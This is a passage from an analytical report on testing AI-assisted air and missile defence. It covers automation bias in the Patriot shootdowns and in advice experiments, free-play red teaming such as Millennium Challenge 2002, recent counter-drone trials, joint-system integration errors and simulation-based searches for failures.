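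The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both shootings and a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, and the panel was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix. It also found that air-defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq, where the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights.

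That mixture was dangerous. If IFF had failed on one flight in a hundred, about 410 friendly flights would have given no reply. Since there were only nine missiles, about 98 per cent of silent tracks would have been friendly.

Much of the Tornado account is well established. The investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and could document the classification criteria, the missing code, the absent data links and the training. Other conclusions are inferences. The investigators judged that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, and that a fuller air picture would probably have helped the crew recognise it as friendly. They also counted the missing unencrypted code as a contributory factor, but loading it would not have produced a reply if a power failure had disabled all of the aircraft's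 IFF equipment.

The official accounts place the emphasis differently. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the ground. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

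That automation bias caused the shootings is also an inference. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the chief of US air defence artillery worried about "unwarranted trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate crew performance. But the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado followed their rules and had been trained to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues argue that when procedures tell people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. If so, retraining crews would not be enough, and the procedures would have to change. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

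The claim that Patriot also displayed missiles that did not exist has weaker support. It comes from Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, in an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's mentions such tracks.

The classification that led to the loss of the Tornado was rule-based. Investigators could read the criteria that programmers had written, and they judged them too broad. The case is therefore evidence about crews who work with automation, not about machine learning. With a learned classifier, investigators would have no written criteria to read, so testers have more reason to find out beforehand whether crews notice its mistakes.

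### Experiments on AI advice

Few recent experiments use air-defence crews, but some use similar tasks. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public in nine countries, aged 25 or younger, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from three features of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters controlled whether the advice was right.

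In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The public had scored only 52 per cent during practice, hardly better than guessing, compared with the cadets' 77 per cent, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own judgement. The gap remains, however, after the model adjusts for practice scores.

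The figures for ignoring correct advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. They say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, which gives about 520 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, even those in which a cadet was right from the start and had no reason to switch. The true rate of aversion could therefore be far lower than reported.

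Cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of trials) than when they heard that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). This is sensible, but it means a favourable test report can itself make a crew less likely to question the machine.

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect of wrong advice. In the Dstl-funded experiment, 17 people viewed a virtual landscape from a drone and had 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or a non-target. A coloured marker immediately showed the AI's classification, which participants knew could be wrong. The researchers later combined the individual answers into simulated team votes. In poor light, pairs were right 91.7 per cent of the time when the marker was right. When it was wrong, the average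 individual was right only 43.5 per cent of the time.

Larger teams did not make up for wrong markers. With right markers, votes by eight people were correct 99.0 per cent of the time. With wrong markers, accuracy fell from 46.5 per cent for pairs to 42.7 per cent for groups of eight, because the marker had pushed many members towards the same mistake. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, as even the most confident answers were right only about 58 per cent of the time. The experiment had no condition without AI, so it cannot show whether the advice helped overall. Team members also never talked to each other, as a real crew would.

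The timing of the advice may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. The cadets had to answer before they saw any advice, whereas the drone observers saw the marker while they were still deciding. A Patriot screen is closer to the drone task, because the symbol already includes the computer's classification. The drone observers also had less time and worse visibility, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

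Neither study compared different time limits. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined time pressure, but with pathologists instead of air defenders. It found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases, and reliance on the AI rose significantly when time was short. AI support reduced the general loss of performance under time pressure, but the harm from automation bias seemed to grow. The pathologists were also reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was right.

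### Separating the machine's errors from the team's

A test that reports only the crew's final score cannot show whether a mistake began with the classifier or with the person who trusted it. Testers can separate the two by running the same raids with the operator alone, the machine alone, and both together. When tested alone, the operator sees the sensor data without the machine's classification or recommendation. When the machine is tested alone, it processes a recording, with no weapon connected.

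Crews remember raids, so each crew should see a given raid only once. One crew can face the first raid alone and the second with the classifier's advice, while another crew has advice for the first raid and faces the second alone. When crews have advice, testers also need to plant wrong advice at a known rate, because waiting for a good classifier to make natural mistakes would take too long. If it errs once in 1,000 tracks, 10,000 tracks produce only about ten errors.

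If m is the share of wrong recommendations, a the chance that the operator accepts a wrong one and r the chance that he rejects a right one, then

team error = m × a + (1 − m) × r.

In an invented example, operators accept 60 per cent of a machine's wrong recommendations and reject 2 per cent of its right ones. Without the machine, they misjudge 15 per cent of tracks. A red team's deception raises the machine's error rate from 5 to 40 per cent.

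| Condition | Errors in an ordinary raid | Errors when the red team deceives the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 15% | 15% |
| Machine alone | 5% | 40% |
| Both together | 4.9% | 25.2% |

In ordinary raids, operators add almost nothing to the machine's accuracy. Under attack, they prevent many of its mistakes, but the crew would still do better without its advice. For the advice to help under attack, operators would need to accept fewer than about 35 per cent of wrong recommendations. Testers would miss this if they measured only the complete system in ordinary raids.

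The formula assumes that operators do not become more suspicious as errors accumulate. Testers should therefore record the first few errors separately and try more than one planting rate. If a fifth of the advice is wrong, crews may learn to distrust it within minutes, which would hide the bias that builds up over months of correct advice. The planted errors should resemble those the red team has found in the real classifier, because crews may easily catch random ones. Testers should also include missing alarms, friends marked as enemies and enemies marked as friends, and score each type separately.

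Tests also need to vary the operators' workload. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes a two-stage experiment with dots that moved across a screen. The researchers first measured how well people working alone told hostile dots from harmless ones at different workloads. They then used a second group to compare ways to divide the decisions between person and machine. They excluded anyone who completed less than 55 per cent of the tasks, which left 18 of the first 28 participants. In an air-defence test, the results from those ten excluded participants would be among the most important, because an attacker who overloads a crew wants it to fall behind.

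The display can also cause errors. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. A new screen layout may therefore require another test even if the classifier has not changed. The Department of Defense wants such work done during development. It lists human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (trust that matches a system's real reliability) among the areas where testing helps avoid costly rework.

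### Human approval as a safeguard

Supporters of human approval argue that a person can stop a machine's mistake before a missile leaves the launcher. After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. Critics reply that an operator who has only a few seconds to press a button cannot exercise real judgement.

Part of the disagreement is about what the operator has to do. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, has described the system as having "automated operations" with a human override. An operator who freezes prevents the shot if the weapon needs his approval, but lets it go ahead if he can only override it.

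The West Point experiment provides some evidence for the supporters' view. Cadets with no more than 10 seconds for a task usually kept their own answer when the advice was wrong, so a short deadline does not always eliminate judgement. But they had a clear picture to check and were not under fire. The drone experiment supports the critics' view, since the average participant followed wrong markers more than half the time.

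More time does not guarantee a better decision either. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, even as word spread that the target might be friendly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that another missile narrowly missed a second jet, and that an unexpectedly early Houthi attack had added to the crew's stress. The case shows that people can leave available time unused, though it is not evidence about AI advice.

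Independent information may matter as much as time. The cadets could compare the advice with the aircraft in front of them, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only a missile symbol, no IFF reply and no wider air picture. The drone team votes suggest that a second person who sees only the same symbol adds little protection. An approval step is more credible when the operator can check a sensor or data link that the classifier did not use, and is allowed to disagree with the classifier.

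Accident histories cannot show how often human approval works as a safeguard. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence operators, examines the Patriot shootings and the destruction of airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020. When a crew correctly refuses to fire, there is usually no crash to investigate, so a collection of disasters leaves out the safeguard's successes. Experiments can count both successes and failures, but so far they have used cadets, students doing a simple task or people in other professions instead of crews under attack.

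Waiting is also dangerous. Against a real anti-radiation missile, waiting the extra minute that might have saved the Tornado could have killed the Patriot crew. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve aircraft and missiles at the same time, and an enemy can create this situation by attacking while friendly aircraft are returning to base.

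## Live trials and joint exercises

To learn whether a crew can tell a returning friendly aircraft from a missile during an attack, testers have to fly both over real operators. Armed forces do this in live trials and in joint exercises, where several services, countries or companies work together. The names they give these events do not reliably describe what took place. DVIDS's *JIATF 401 Validates Next-Generation Counter-Drone Technology at Yuma* (2026), a US military press release, calls one two-day event for a counter-drone system a demonstration, an evaluation and a series of operational tests. It does not give the number of drones that flew or the number the system stopped.

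### Three questions to ask

It is more useful to ask who chooses the attack, whether the attacker is allowed to win, and who records the result. The answers below are typical, but many real events mix the types.

| Type | Who chooses the attack? | May the attacker win? | Who records the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The sponsor or the seller | Rarely, since the aim is to show that something works | The sponsor or the seller |
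| Experiment | The experimenters, to test an idea | Yes, if they can learn from the failure, but they may then reset | The experimenters |
| Training exercise | The exercise director, to practise set tasks | For a while, if the defenders learn from it | Trainers, mainly for the unit |
| Free-play trial | The opposing commander, within limits fixed beforehand | Yes, and the result stands | People independent of both sides |

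Free play means that the opposing side chooses its own actions and may win. Slate contrasts it with the more common scripted war game, in which both sides must carry out prescribed attacks and responses. Free play still has limits, because drones must stay out of civil air routes and live weapons must point away from people. These limits do little harm if the organisers set them in advance and keep to them whoever is winning. If the organisers add a limit because the attacker has found a way through, the trial no longer measures the defence against that attacker.

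Scripted events are sometimes a better choice than free play. Engineers connecting a new radar to a command post want a target that flies the same path repeatedly, and a new crew needs practice it can learn from. Problems arise when officials present the result of a scripted event as if the defence had beaten an opponent free to choose its own tactics.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-documented dispute over free play concerns Millennium Challenge, a US exercise held in July and August 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed new ways for the services to fight together, combined live troops with computer-simulated forces at 25 locations. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, co-written by a member of the opposing side in the exercise, reports that teachers had used Millennium Challenge for over a decade as an example of how not to run a war game. The exercise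 tested ideas about command, not machine learning, but a trial of an AI-enabled defence could go wrong in the same way.

Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, puts the cost of the exercise at $250 million. A Blue team of 350 played the US force of 2007, with some weapons the Pentagon did not expect to field until later. A Red team of 90 played a hostile state on the Gulf under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. Van Riper had reason to distrust the scoring, because in a game the year before, the controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the Blue commander never knew where they were.

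Van Riper expected Blue to attack, so he struck first, as soon as its ships came within range. His forces fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. In his declassified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper explains that he sent sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal with lights so that Blue could not intercept them. He had flown a rehearsal on 26 July with about two thirds of the aircraft, and noted no reaction from Blue. According to Zenko, the simulated attack overwhelmed the fleet's Aegis defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

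General Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, had the controllers refloat the fleet. Van Riper reports that they recorded only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He says they chose that number so that Blue could continue.

The controllers also restricted what Red could do:

- Red could not start a major attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. The controllers revised the night rules twice, and the last version allowed Blue to start fighting on land at night but not Red.
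- Red could not fire on the transport aircraft that carried Blue's landing force. It also had to expose its air defences so that Blue could destroy them.
- The exercise director refused Red's requests to use its chemical weapons.
- When Blue lacked the strength to assault four islands, the controllers had the Red troops on two of them surrender.
- Blue could not find the Red commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his location each day until a raid killed him.

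From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to Red's chief of staff. Van Riper stepped down as commander but stayed on as an adviser. He concluded that Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think, adapt or win.

He also warns in his report against drawing conclusions from Blue's apparent success against ballistic missiles. Blue had fired 67 more interceptors of one advanced type than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. The simulation also had faults that helped Red, so the exercise provides little evidence for or against missile defence.

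### How the organisers defended the reset

Kernan and Cash (2002), in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, gave the organisers' case at a Pentagon briefing that September. Kernan said that Van Riper had judged the event as an exercise, when it was an experiment to test ideas about command. In a real war, commanders would have waited for chemical weapons to disperse or for better conditions, but the military could spare its transport aircraft for only 36 hours.

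Kernan also described two faults in the simulation. Live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes, and the software copied their positions, which placed the simulated fleet within sight of the enemy coast instead of over the horizon. The ships' simulated self-defence weapons kept firing at civilian traffic, so the staff switched them off.

These serious faults mean that the sinking is not good evidence of how Aegis would have performed. Van Riper's report addresses them in part. After learning that Blue's missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles in the simulation, a retired naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship. But his recount did not correct the fleet's position. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog that defends the reset, acknowledges that the official report does not name the simulation faults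 as the cause of the loss.

One of Red's successes does not depend on the simulation. Major General Cash, who directed the experiments, said that Blue's staff failed to foresee the attack, although the controllers could see it coming and Blue's commander suspected it. This failure came before any missile was launched, so the ships' positions and missing weapons cannot explain it. Cash blamed a new intelligence method, which was one of the ideas being tested. An opponent free to choose its own actions had exposed a weakness that the organisers considered useful to know about.

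The organisers had a good case for refloating the fleet. About 13,500 people were taking part, and sending them home after a few days would have wasted two years of preparation. But the tight schedule did not justify counting Blue's later successes as victories over an enemy free to choose its own actions. Before the exercise, Kernan had promised free play and said that Red could win. At the briefing, he said he wished he had not used the phrase "free play", but still denied that his command had settled the outcome in advance. In its final report, which Zenko quotes, the command acknowledged that the controllers had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted".

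The organisers could have recorded the sinking as the result of a first round, corrected the faults and repeated the attack in simulation. The live landing could have gone ahead separately as training. Kernan said he would prefer to test such ideas mainly in simulation, where the staff can stop, reset and try again.

Cash's further defence was that Van Riper had confused an opposing force, which plays the enemy in an exercise, with a red team, which attacks an idea from the day someone writes it down. The distinction is useful, but it does not answer Van Riper's main objection. If the opposing force has to follow the organisers' orders, its defeat cannot show that the idea works against an enemy who is not bound by them.

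### Falcon Peak 26.2

US Northern Command, which defends US territory, has held the Falcon Peak counter-drone trials since October 2024. The fourth, Falcon Peak 26.2, ended in September 2026 at Yuma Proving Ground, a desert test range in Arizona. Emery (2026), in *Operation Falcon Peak 26.2 concludes testing at YPG*, calls it both an experiment and a demonstration. The targets were drones in the two smallest US military size classes, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Begins Falcon Peak Counter-Drone Experiment With Focus On Southern Border*.

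*What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) describes three lanes: one for drones that intercept other drones, one for shotgun-type weapons, and one for sensors. At least 20 vendors took part, with 15 to 30 opportunities to intercept a drone. It is unclear whether that range is per vendor or the total. If it is the total, vendors averaged at most 1.5 opportunities each, which is enough to show that a product can work but not how often it does.

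For the first time in the series, the organisers supplied common command software, Lattice, made by the US defence company Anduril. Every vendor had to send its sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data to Lattice. This tested whether each vendor's product works with a system that somebody else controls, which a vendor cannot show alone. Vincent calls Lattice autonomous, but does not say which of its functions, if any, are learned.

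The published accounts give few details of the attack. Vincent does not report how the target drones flew, who chose their routes or how many got through. Her photograph of a pile of parts from downed drones shows that some interceptions succeeded. No count of failures appears to be public as of early October 2026. Ekonomim's *Pentagon sınır güvenliğinde doktrin mi değiştiriyor?* reports that an AI-guided interceptor drone called Bumblebee took part, and that its maker claims a direct hit rate above 70 per cent, which is not a result from Yuma.

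The location also made the task easier. Northern Command's director of operations said the runway had few buildings or radars nearby that could cause interference (Vincent, 2026, *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*). He expects new problems at the next event, which will take place in a city.

More is known about the attackers at the previous year's event, Falcon Peak 25.2, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Unmanned Airspace's *US military exercise focuses on defeating small drones* reports that soldiers from the 10th Special Forces Group played the adversary and flew routes typical of a real threat. The organisers ran hundreds of incursions, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Some involved several drones, varied flight paths and navigation equipment that emitted no signal for a radio detector to find. The deputy test director said that the defences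 were "successful in some, not successful in others", which does not show which attacks worked or against which defence.

### Trials in Latvia, at sea and in California

NATO's FUSE trials in Latvia focused mainly on connecting systems. IBTimes UK dates them to 29 and 30 October without giving a year. Participants tested a shared digital network and AI tools that combine national data and suggest targets. One stated aim is to cut the time between receiving information and making a decision by more than half. Humans would keep authority over engagements. The article describes no opposing side and gives no results. Without an opponent, a shorter decision time is hard to interpret, because a faster system may also reach the wrong decision sooner.

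In Formidable Shield 2025, a NATO live-fire exercise, two Aegis destroyers engaged ballistic targets. DOT&E does not report how many they hit. It did not observe the event, which did not need a DOT&E-approved test plan. The crews faced real targets under a shared command, and the exercise may still have been excellent training, but no independent check of the result is known.

US Africa Command is developing a defence called CURTAIN CALL, which launches a group of drones into the path of attacking ones. AFRICOM (2026) reports a second test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, from 27 April to 1 May. Cameras and other sensors alerted an operator, who approved the launch. The team compared an attack by one drone with a coordinated attack by several, and found that the system responded faster than in its first test in February. The command says the test revealed technical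 limitations but doesn't list them. DroneXL (2026) notes that the command released no confirmed count of interceptions.

The table puts the three questions to each event, using only what is public.

| Event | Who chose the attack? | Could the attacker win? | Who recorded the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Challenge, to 28 July | Mostly the Red commander | He did, and the controllers reset the fleet | The controllers |
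| Millennium Challenge, from 29 July | Increasingly the controllers | No | The controllers |
| Falcon Peak 25.2 | Soldiers flew it; their freedom is unknown | Some attacks succeeded | Northern Command; no public count |
| Falcon Peak 26.2 | Not stated | Not stated | Organisers and range staff, presumably; no public count |
| NATO trials in Latvia | No opposing side described | Not stated | NATO and participants, presumably; no public results |
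| Formidable Shield 2025 | The exercise planners, presumably | Not stated | The participants, presumably; DOT&E did not observe |
| CURTAIN CALL, second test | The test team, presumably | Not stated | Africa Command; no public count |

Falcon Peak 25.2 came closest to free play among the recent events, since people other than the vendors flew the attacks and an official acknowledged failures. The other organisers may have done more than they have published. None of the accounts mentions Ukrainians as the opposing side. Ukrainian crews who have recently flown drones against working defences would be a valuable addition, because they know tactics that a test team might not think of.

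### What only a joint trial can show

Parts that pass their own tests can fail when combined, even without a cyber attack. DOT&E's five main challenges for the US missile-defence network include interoperability and immature coordination of engagements. The planned defence of Guam is especially hard because it places new and existing systems close together, with overlapping areas to watch. DOT&E says the Guam programme office still lacks much of the data it needs on how these systems will share engagements, and does not have enough resources to collect it.

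Problems usually start with shared tracks. If one radar's bearing is wrong by half a degree, it misplaces a drone 20 kilometres away by about 175 metres. Command software that merges tracks less than 100 metres apart would show that drone as two if another radar placed it correctly, and the crew might fire at both. Widening the limit to 200 metres would fix this error but could merge the tracks of two real drones flying side by side. Testing either radar alone would not reveal the problem, because each produces one steady track.

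Even with perfect tracks, two batteries may choose the same target. Take a raid of ten drones against two batteries with five interceptors each, where every shot has an independent 80 per cent chance of success. If the batteries share out the targets, they stop eight drones on average. If each picks five at random without knowing the other's choice, the chance that a given drone faces no shot is 25 per cent, one shot 50 per cent and two shots 25 per cent. The average number stopped is

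10 × (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.96) = 6.4.

The average number of leakers rises from 2 to 3.6, although both batteries shoot as accurately as before. The batteries can also make the opposite error, each holding its fire because it expects the other to shoot.

Incompatible data can be harder to notice. At the 2002 briefing, Kernan said that the Army and the Marines had built command systems that could not communicate, so their engineers had to build a link between them. Learned components can be incompatible in a subtler way. Two countries' classifiers may both label a track hostile with a score of 0.8, but one may be right 80 per cent of the time at that score and the other only 60 per cent. Software that treats the scores as equal will give too much weight to the less reliable classifier.

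One report can also arrive twice by different routes. Suppose a track is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and a classifier's report raises the odds that it is hostile to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If another country's system relays the same report and the software counts it as independent evidence, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, even though there is no new information. Testers can detect this error in a joint trial if they record where each report began.

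A common system such as Lattice removes many incompatibilities, but can also hide them. Kernan acknowledged that his staff had given everyone in Millennium Challenge the same hardware and software, so nobody had to integrate different systems. At Yuma, the vendors had to connect their products to Lattice, which was a harder test, but it does not show how those products would work with an ally's software or what would happen if Lattice failed. A red team should disconnect the common system during at least one attack and see whether the separate weapons can keep operating without it.

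NATO members bring their own rules and sensitivities to the joint system, as well as their own equipment. A planning tool may recommend the battery that can shoot first, but its crew may need approval from their own capital. If approval takes 40 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres a second travels two kilometres in that time and may move out of the next battery's reach. Testers will miss this delay if an exercise director gives every approval in advance. A country's rules can also vary by location. US forces, for example, face much tighter legal limits on shooting down drones at home than abroad.

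Testers can find some of these faults without a live trial. DOT&E reports that a rehearsal before a recent series of ground tests revealed many integration problems among the parts of the missile-defence network. Testers can find mismatched messages cheaply in rehearsals, then use live trials for faults that depend on real sensors, real crews and an opponent trying to cause confusion.

### What makes an adversarial trial credible

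The defenders should not know when an attack will come. In Millennium Challenge, Red apparently had to launch its ballistic missiles within set hours and give notice, although the declassified passage has gaps. Advance notice helps software as well as crews. A detector that produced two false alarms an hour at its most sensitive setting would probably produce none in a ten-minute test slot, so the vendor could use that setting with little risk of a false alarm during the test. Over a full day it would produce about 48, and a real crew would lower the sensitivity. Testers can instead announce a period of several days, tell only the safety staff the exact times, and include quiet days and friendly drones.

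The trial also needs repeated rounds, with time after each one for both attackers and defenders to learn what failed and change their methods. The testers should keep the software fixed within a round and record every update between rounds, so that they know which version produced each result. In a hypothetical trial, attackers get 2 of 20 drones through in the first round and 9 of 20 in the second. After the defenders retrain their classifier, 4 of 20 get through in the third. Publishing only the first or last figure would hide how much the attackers had learned by the second round.

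Blue's commander said after Millennium Challenge that everybody had learned from the defeat, and his side did fend off Red's later attacks. But the controllers had restricted Red by then, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better defence.

Ground truth is a record of what happened, made independently of the system under test. For drones, it could come from a position recorder on each target and the range's own radars and cameras. If testers take their record from the defence's command software, any drone the defence never detected will be missing from the results. To find out which part failed, testers also need each sensor's raw data, each classification and the time of each human decision. The new counter-drone lanes at Yuma should help. According to Defense Daily's *Army Establishes Dedicated Counter-Drone Testing Lanes At Yuma*, an Army general said the lanes' instruments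 help vendors understand why a system fails.

Publishing failures is the hardest condition to meet. Military secrecy is an obstacle, and companies may stay away if a poor result could lose them a contract. Both concerns justify withholding some details, but not the whole result. Organisers could publish the number of attacks, interceptions, successful attacks and cancelled runs without naming vendors or describing the tactics that worked. They could give the full record to an independent tester such as DOT&E.

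Long delays in releasing exercise reports defeat much of their purpose. The Spokesman-Review reports that the Pentagon took more than 11 years to process a request for Van Riper's report. The National Security Archive (2024) announced the report's release 22 years after the exercise, when Joint Forces Command no longer existed.

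## Searching for failures in simulation

A live trial gives an attacker dozens of attempts, or at best a few hundred. A simulation can allow thousands, and software can use the results to choose each new attack. Testers can then look for rare failures, and for failures in raids too large or dangerous to fly. However, the search covers only the weapons, sensors and tactics programmed into the simulator, and the software may find attacks that succeed only because of mistakes in the simulator.

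### Three kinds of simulation

An all-digital simulation represents the whole battle in software, including the attacking weapons, radars, interceptors and often the operators. One example is AFSIM, a US Air Force simulator of air warfare that *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as a tool for training, analysis, experiments and mission planning. Digital runs can also count as test evidence. DOT&E reports that in September 2025 the Missile Defense Agency delivered results from all-digital runs for Aegis ships against selected ballistic and hypersonic missiles near the end of their flight. An all-digital simulation does not have to run in real time, so testers can spread thousands of runs over many computers.

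In a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, engineers feed artificial signals to some of the defence's real equipment in a laboratory. This can reveal faults in the real software and its timing that a model leaves out. But the simulation has to keep pace with the equipment, so a ten-minute raid takes ten minutes, and 1,000 raids take about a week of continuous running. The agency used hardware-in-the-loop simulations in five ground tests in fiscal year 2025, one of which also included operational equipment. DOT&E says the agency has sometimes struggled to keep these simulations running in real time as its models grow more complex.

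The third kind feeds simulated threats into a live system. A real crew can then face 60 tracks on its screens while only two drones are flying. In its review of test resources, DOT&E calls for better tools of this type, including Link-Inject-to-Live and Synthetic-Inject-to-Live. The point where the simulated data enters the system determines which parts are tested. If the data enters as finished tracks on the command network, the radar does not have to detect the simulated threats. If those tracks are already labelled as drones or missiles, the classifier is not tested either.

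### Verification, validation and accreditation

Before testers rely on a simulation, they need to know that it works as intended, resembles the real world and suits the purpose.

Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended. For example, a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a tester can halve the distance to a simulated target and check that the echo becomes 16 times as strong.

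Validation compares the program with the real world. When an interceptor hits a missile, the fragments spread out and make it harder for the radar to see anything still flying. Engineers validate a model of this debris by comparing it with recordings from real interceptions. DOT&E says the agency's debris models still need validation, and recommends conducting relevant interception flights before the digital runs that count as evidence.

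The Army assessed three prototypes of its new air-defence radar, LTAMDS, between July and December 2024, partly through a missile flight test and other live events. DOT&E determined that the accreditation of the simulations, their official approval for a stated use, was not valid for the test. The assessment therefore gave no insight into how well the radar works against tactical ballistic missiles, or whether it would survive anti-radiation missiles. It did produce enough data on aircraft and other air-breathing threats, and on reliability and cyber security.

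DOT&E does not say publicly what was wrong with the accreditation, and the lack of full accreditation is not evidence that the radar performs badly against missiles. Four developmental flight tests in fiscal year 2025 did not make up for it, because they took place in a non-operational setting and DOT&E did not use them to judge effectiveness. DOT&E wants the simulations fully accredited before the radar's main operational test, but the Army plans to send two specially configured radars to Guam before then.

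### A search step by step

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, describe an automated search for failures in self-driving cars. The same steps would work for an air defence:

1. Testers define the scenario space, which is the list of features that can vary and the range of each. An emergency-braking test in the study has three: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and how close the car is when the pedestrian starts to cross. For a raid, they might be the number of drones, their height, the gaps between them and the power of a jammer.
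2. They choose a failure score that measures how close the defence came to failing. A pass or fail gives the search too little guidance. If the score is the distance from the protected site at which the last drone fell, a raid stopped at 300 metres is more promising than one stopped at five kilometres.
3. An optimiser picks the next scenarios. It keeps the ones that came closest to failure, mixes their settings, alters some at random and runs the results. Testers can instead use a learning opponent, which makes choices during the attack, such as when to turn.
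4. Testers rerun each failure to confirm it, first in the same simulator and then, if they can, in a more detailed one or on real equipment.

The rerun is necessary because the same inputs do not always give the same result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) examines two causes. A lift controller's behaviour varied between runs because its software made random choices, while a simulated robot's varied because of differences in how the computers executed the test. A raid that beats a defence in one rerun out of ten exposes a real weakness if the randomness comes from the defence, but not if it comes from the test computers.

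Companies already sell such tools for air defence. OptTek's *Continuous Test & Evaluation for AI-Powered Fire Control* advertises software that maps where an AI fire-control program has a 50 per cent chance of a kill and checks whether each new version performs worse. The page gives no results, so it shows only that the product exists.

### What 1,000 runs can find

If failures fill a share f of the scenario space and testers pick n scenarios at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

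1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the failure rate per run, f, is 0.1 per cent, 1,000 runs have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one failure, and 3,000 runs have a 95 per cent chance. Testers who stop at 1,000 runs therefore have a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

A guided search can find many more failures if near misses surround them. Suppose the raids in which a drone gets within 500 metres fill 5 per cent of the space and include every failure. One raid in 50 within this zone is then a failure. If testers use 200 random runs to find the zone and the other 800 to search inside it, they can expect 800 × 0.02, or 16, failures. But if the failures lie in a pocket with no near misses around it, those 800 runs will miss them.

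| Where the failures lie | 1,000 random runs | 200 random and 800 guided runs |
|---|---|---|
| Among near misses | 63% chance of at least one; 1 expected | Almost certain to find one; about 16 expected |
| In an isolated pocket | 63% chance of at least one; 1 expected | 18% chance of at least one; 0.2 expected |

Isolated pockets of failure are a serious possibility with learned components because their performance can change abruptly. Testers cannot rule them out by simulating only the hardest raids. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined eight autopilots and found that passing a critical test did not imply passing less critical ones. Similarly, a defence that stops 30 drones might let one through when only 12 attack, so some runs should always be random and some should be easy.

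Testers also can't read the failure rate directly from the count of failures in a guided search. In the first row of the table, the search finds about 16 failures in 1,000 runs, or 1.6 per cent, although failures fill only 0.1 per cent of the space. If the 800 guided runs sampled the zone evenly, testers could recover the true share by multiplying the zone's share of the space (0.05) by the failure rate inside it (0.02), which gives 0.001. An optimiser that keeps moving towards the worst raids does not sample evenly, and correcting for its choices is much harder.

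*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn et al., 2026) separates three easily confused tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, f. Guided search is best suited to the first two. If it finds nothing, the defence may be good or the search may be poor, whereas a long series of random runs without a failure at least puts an upper limit on f.

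### Adaptive stress testing

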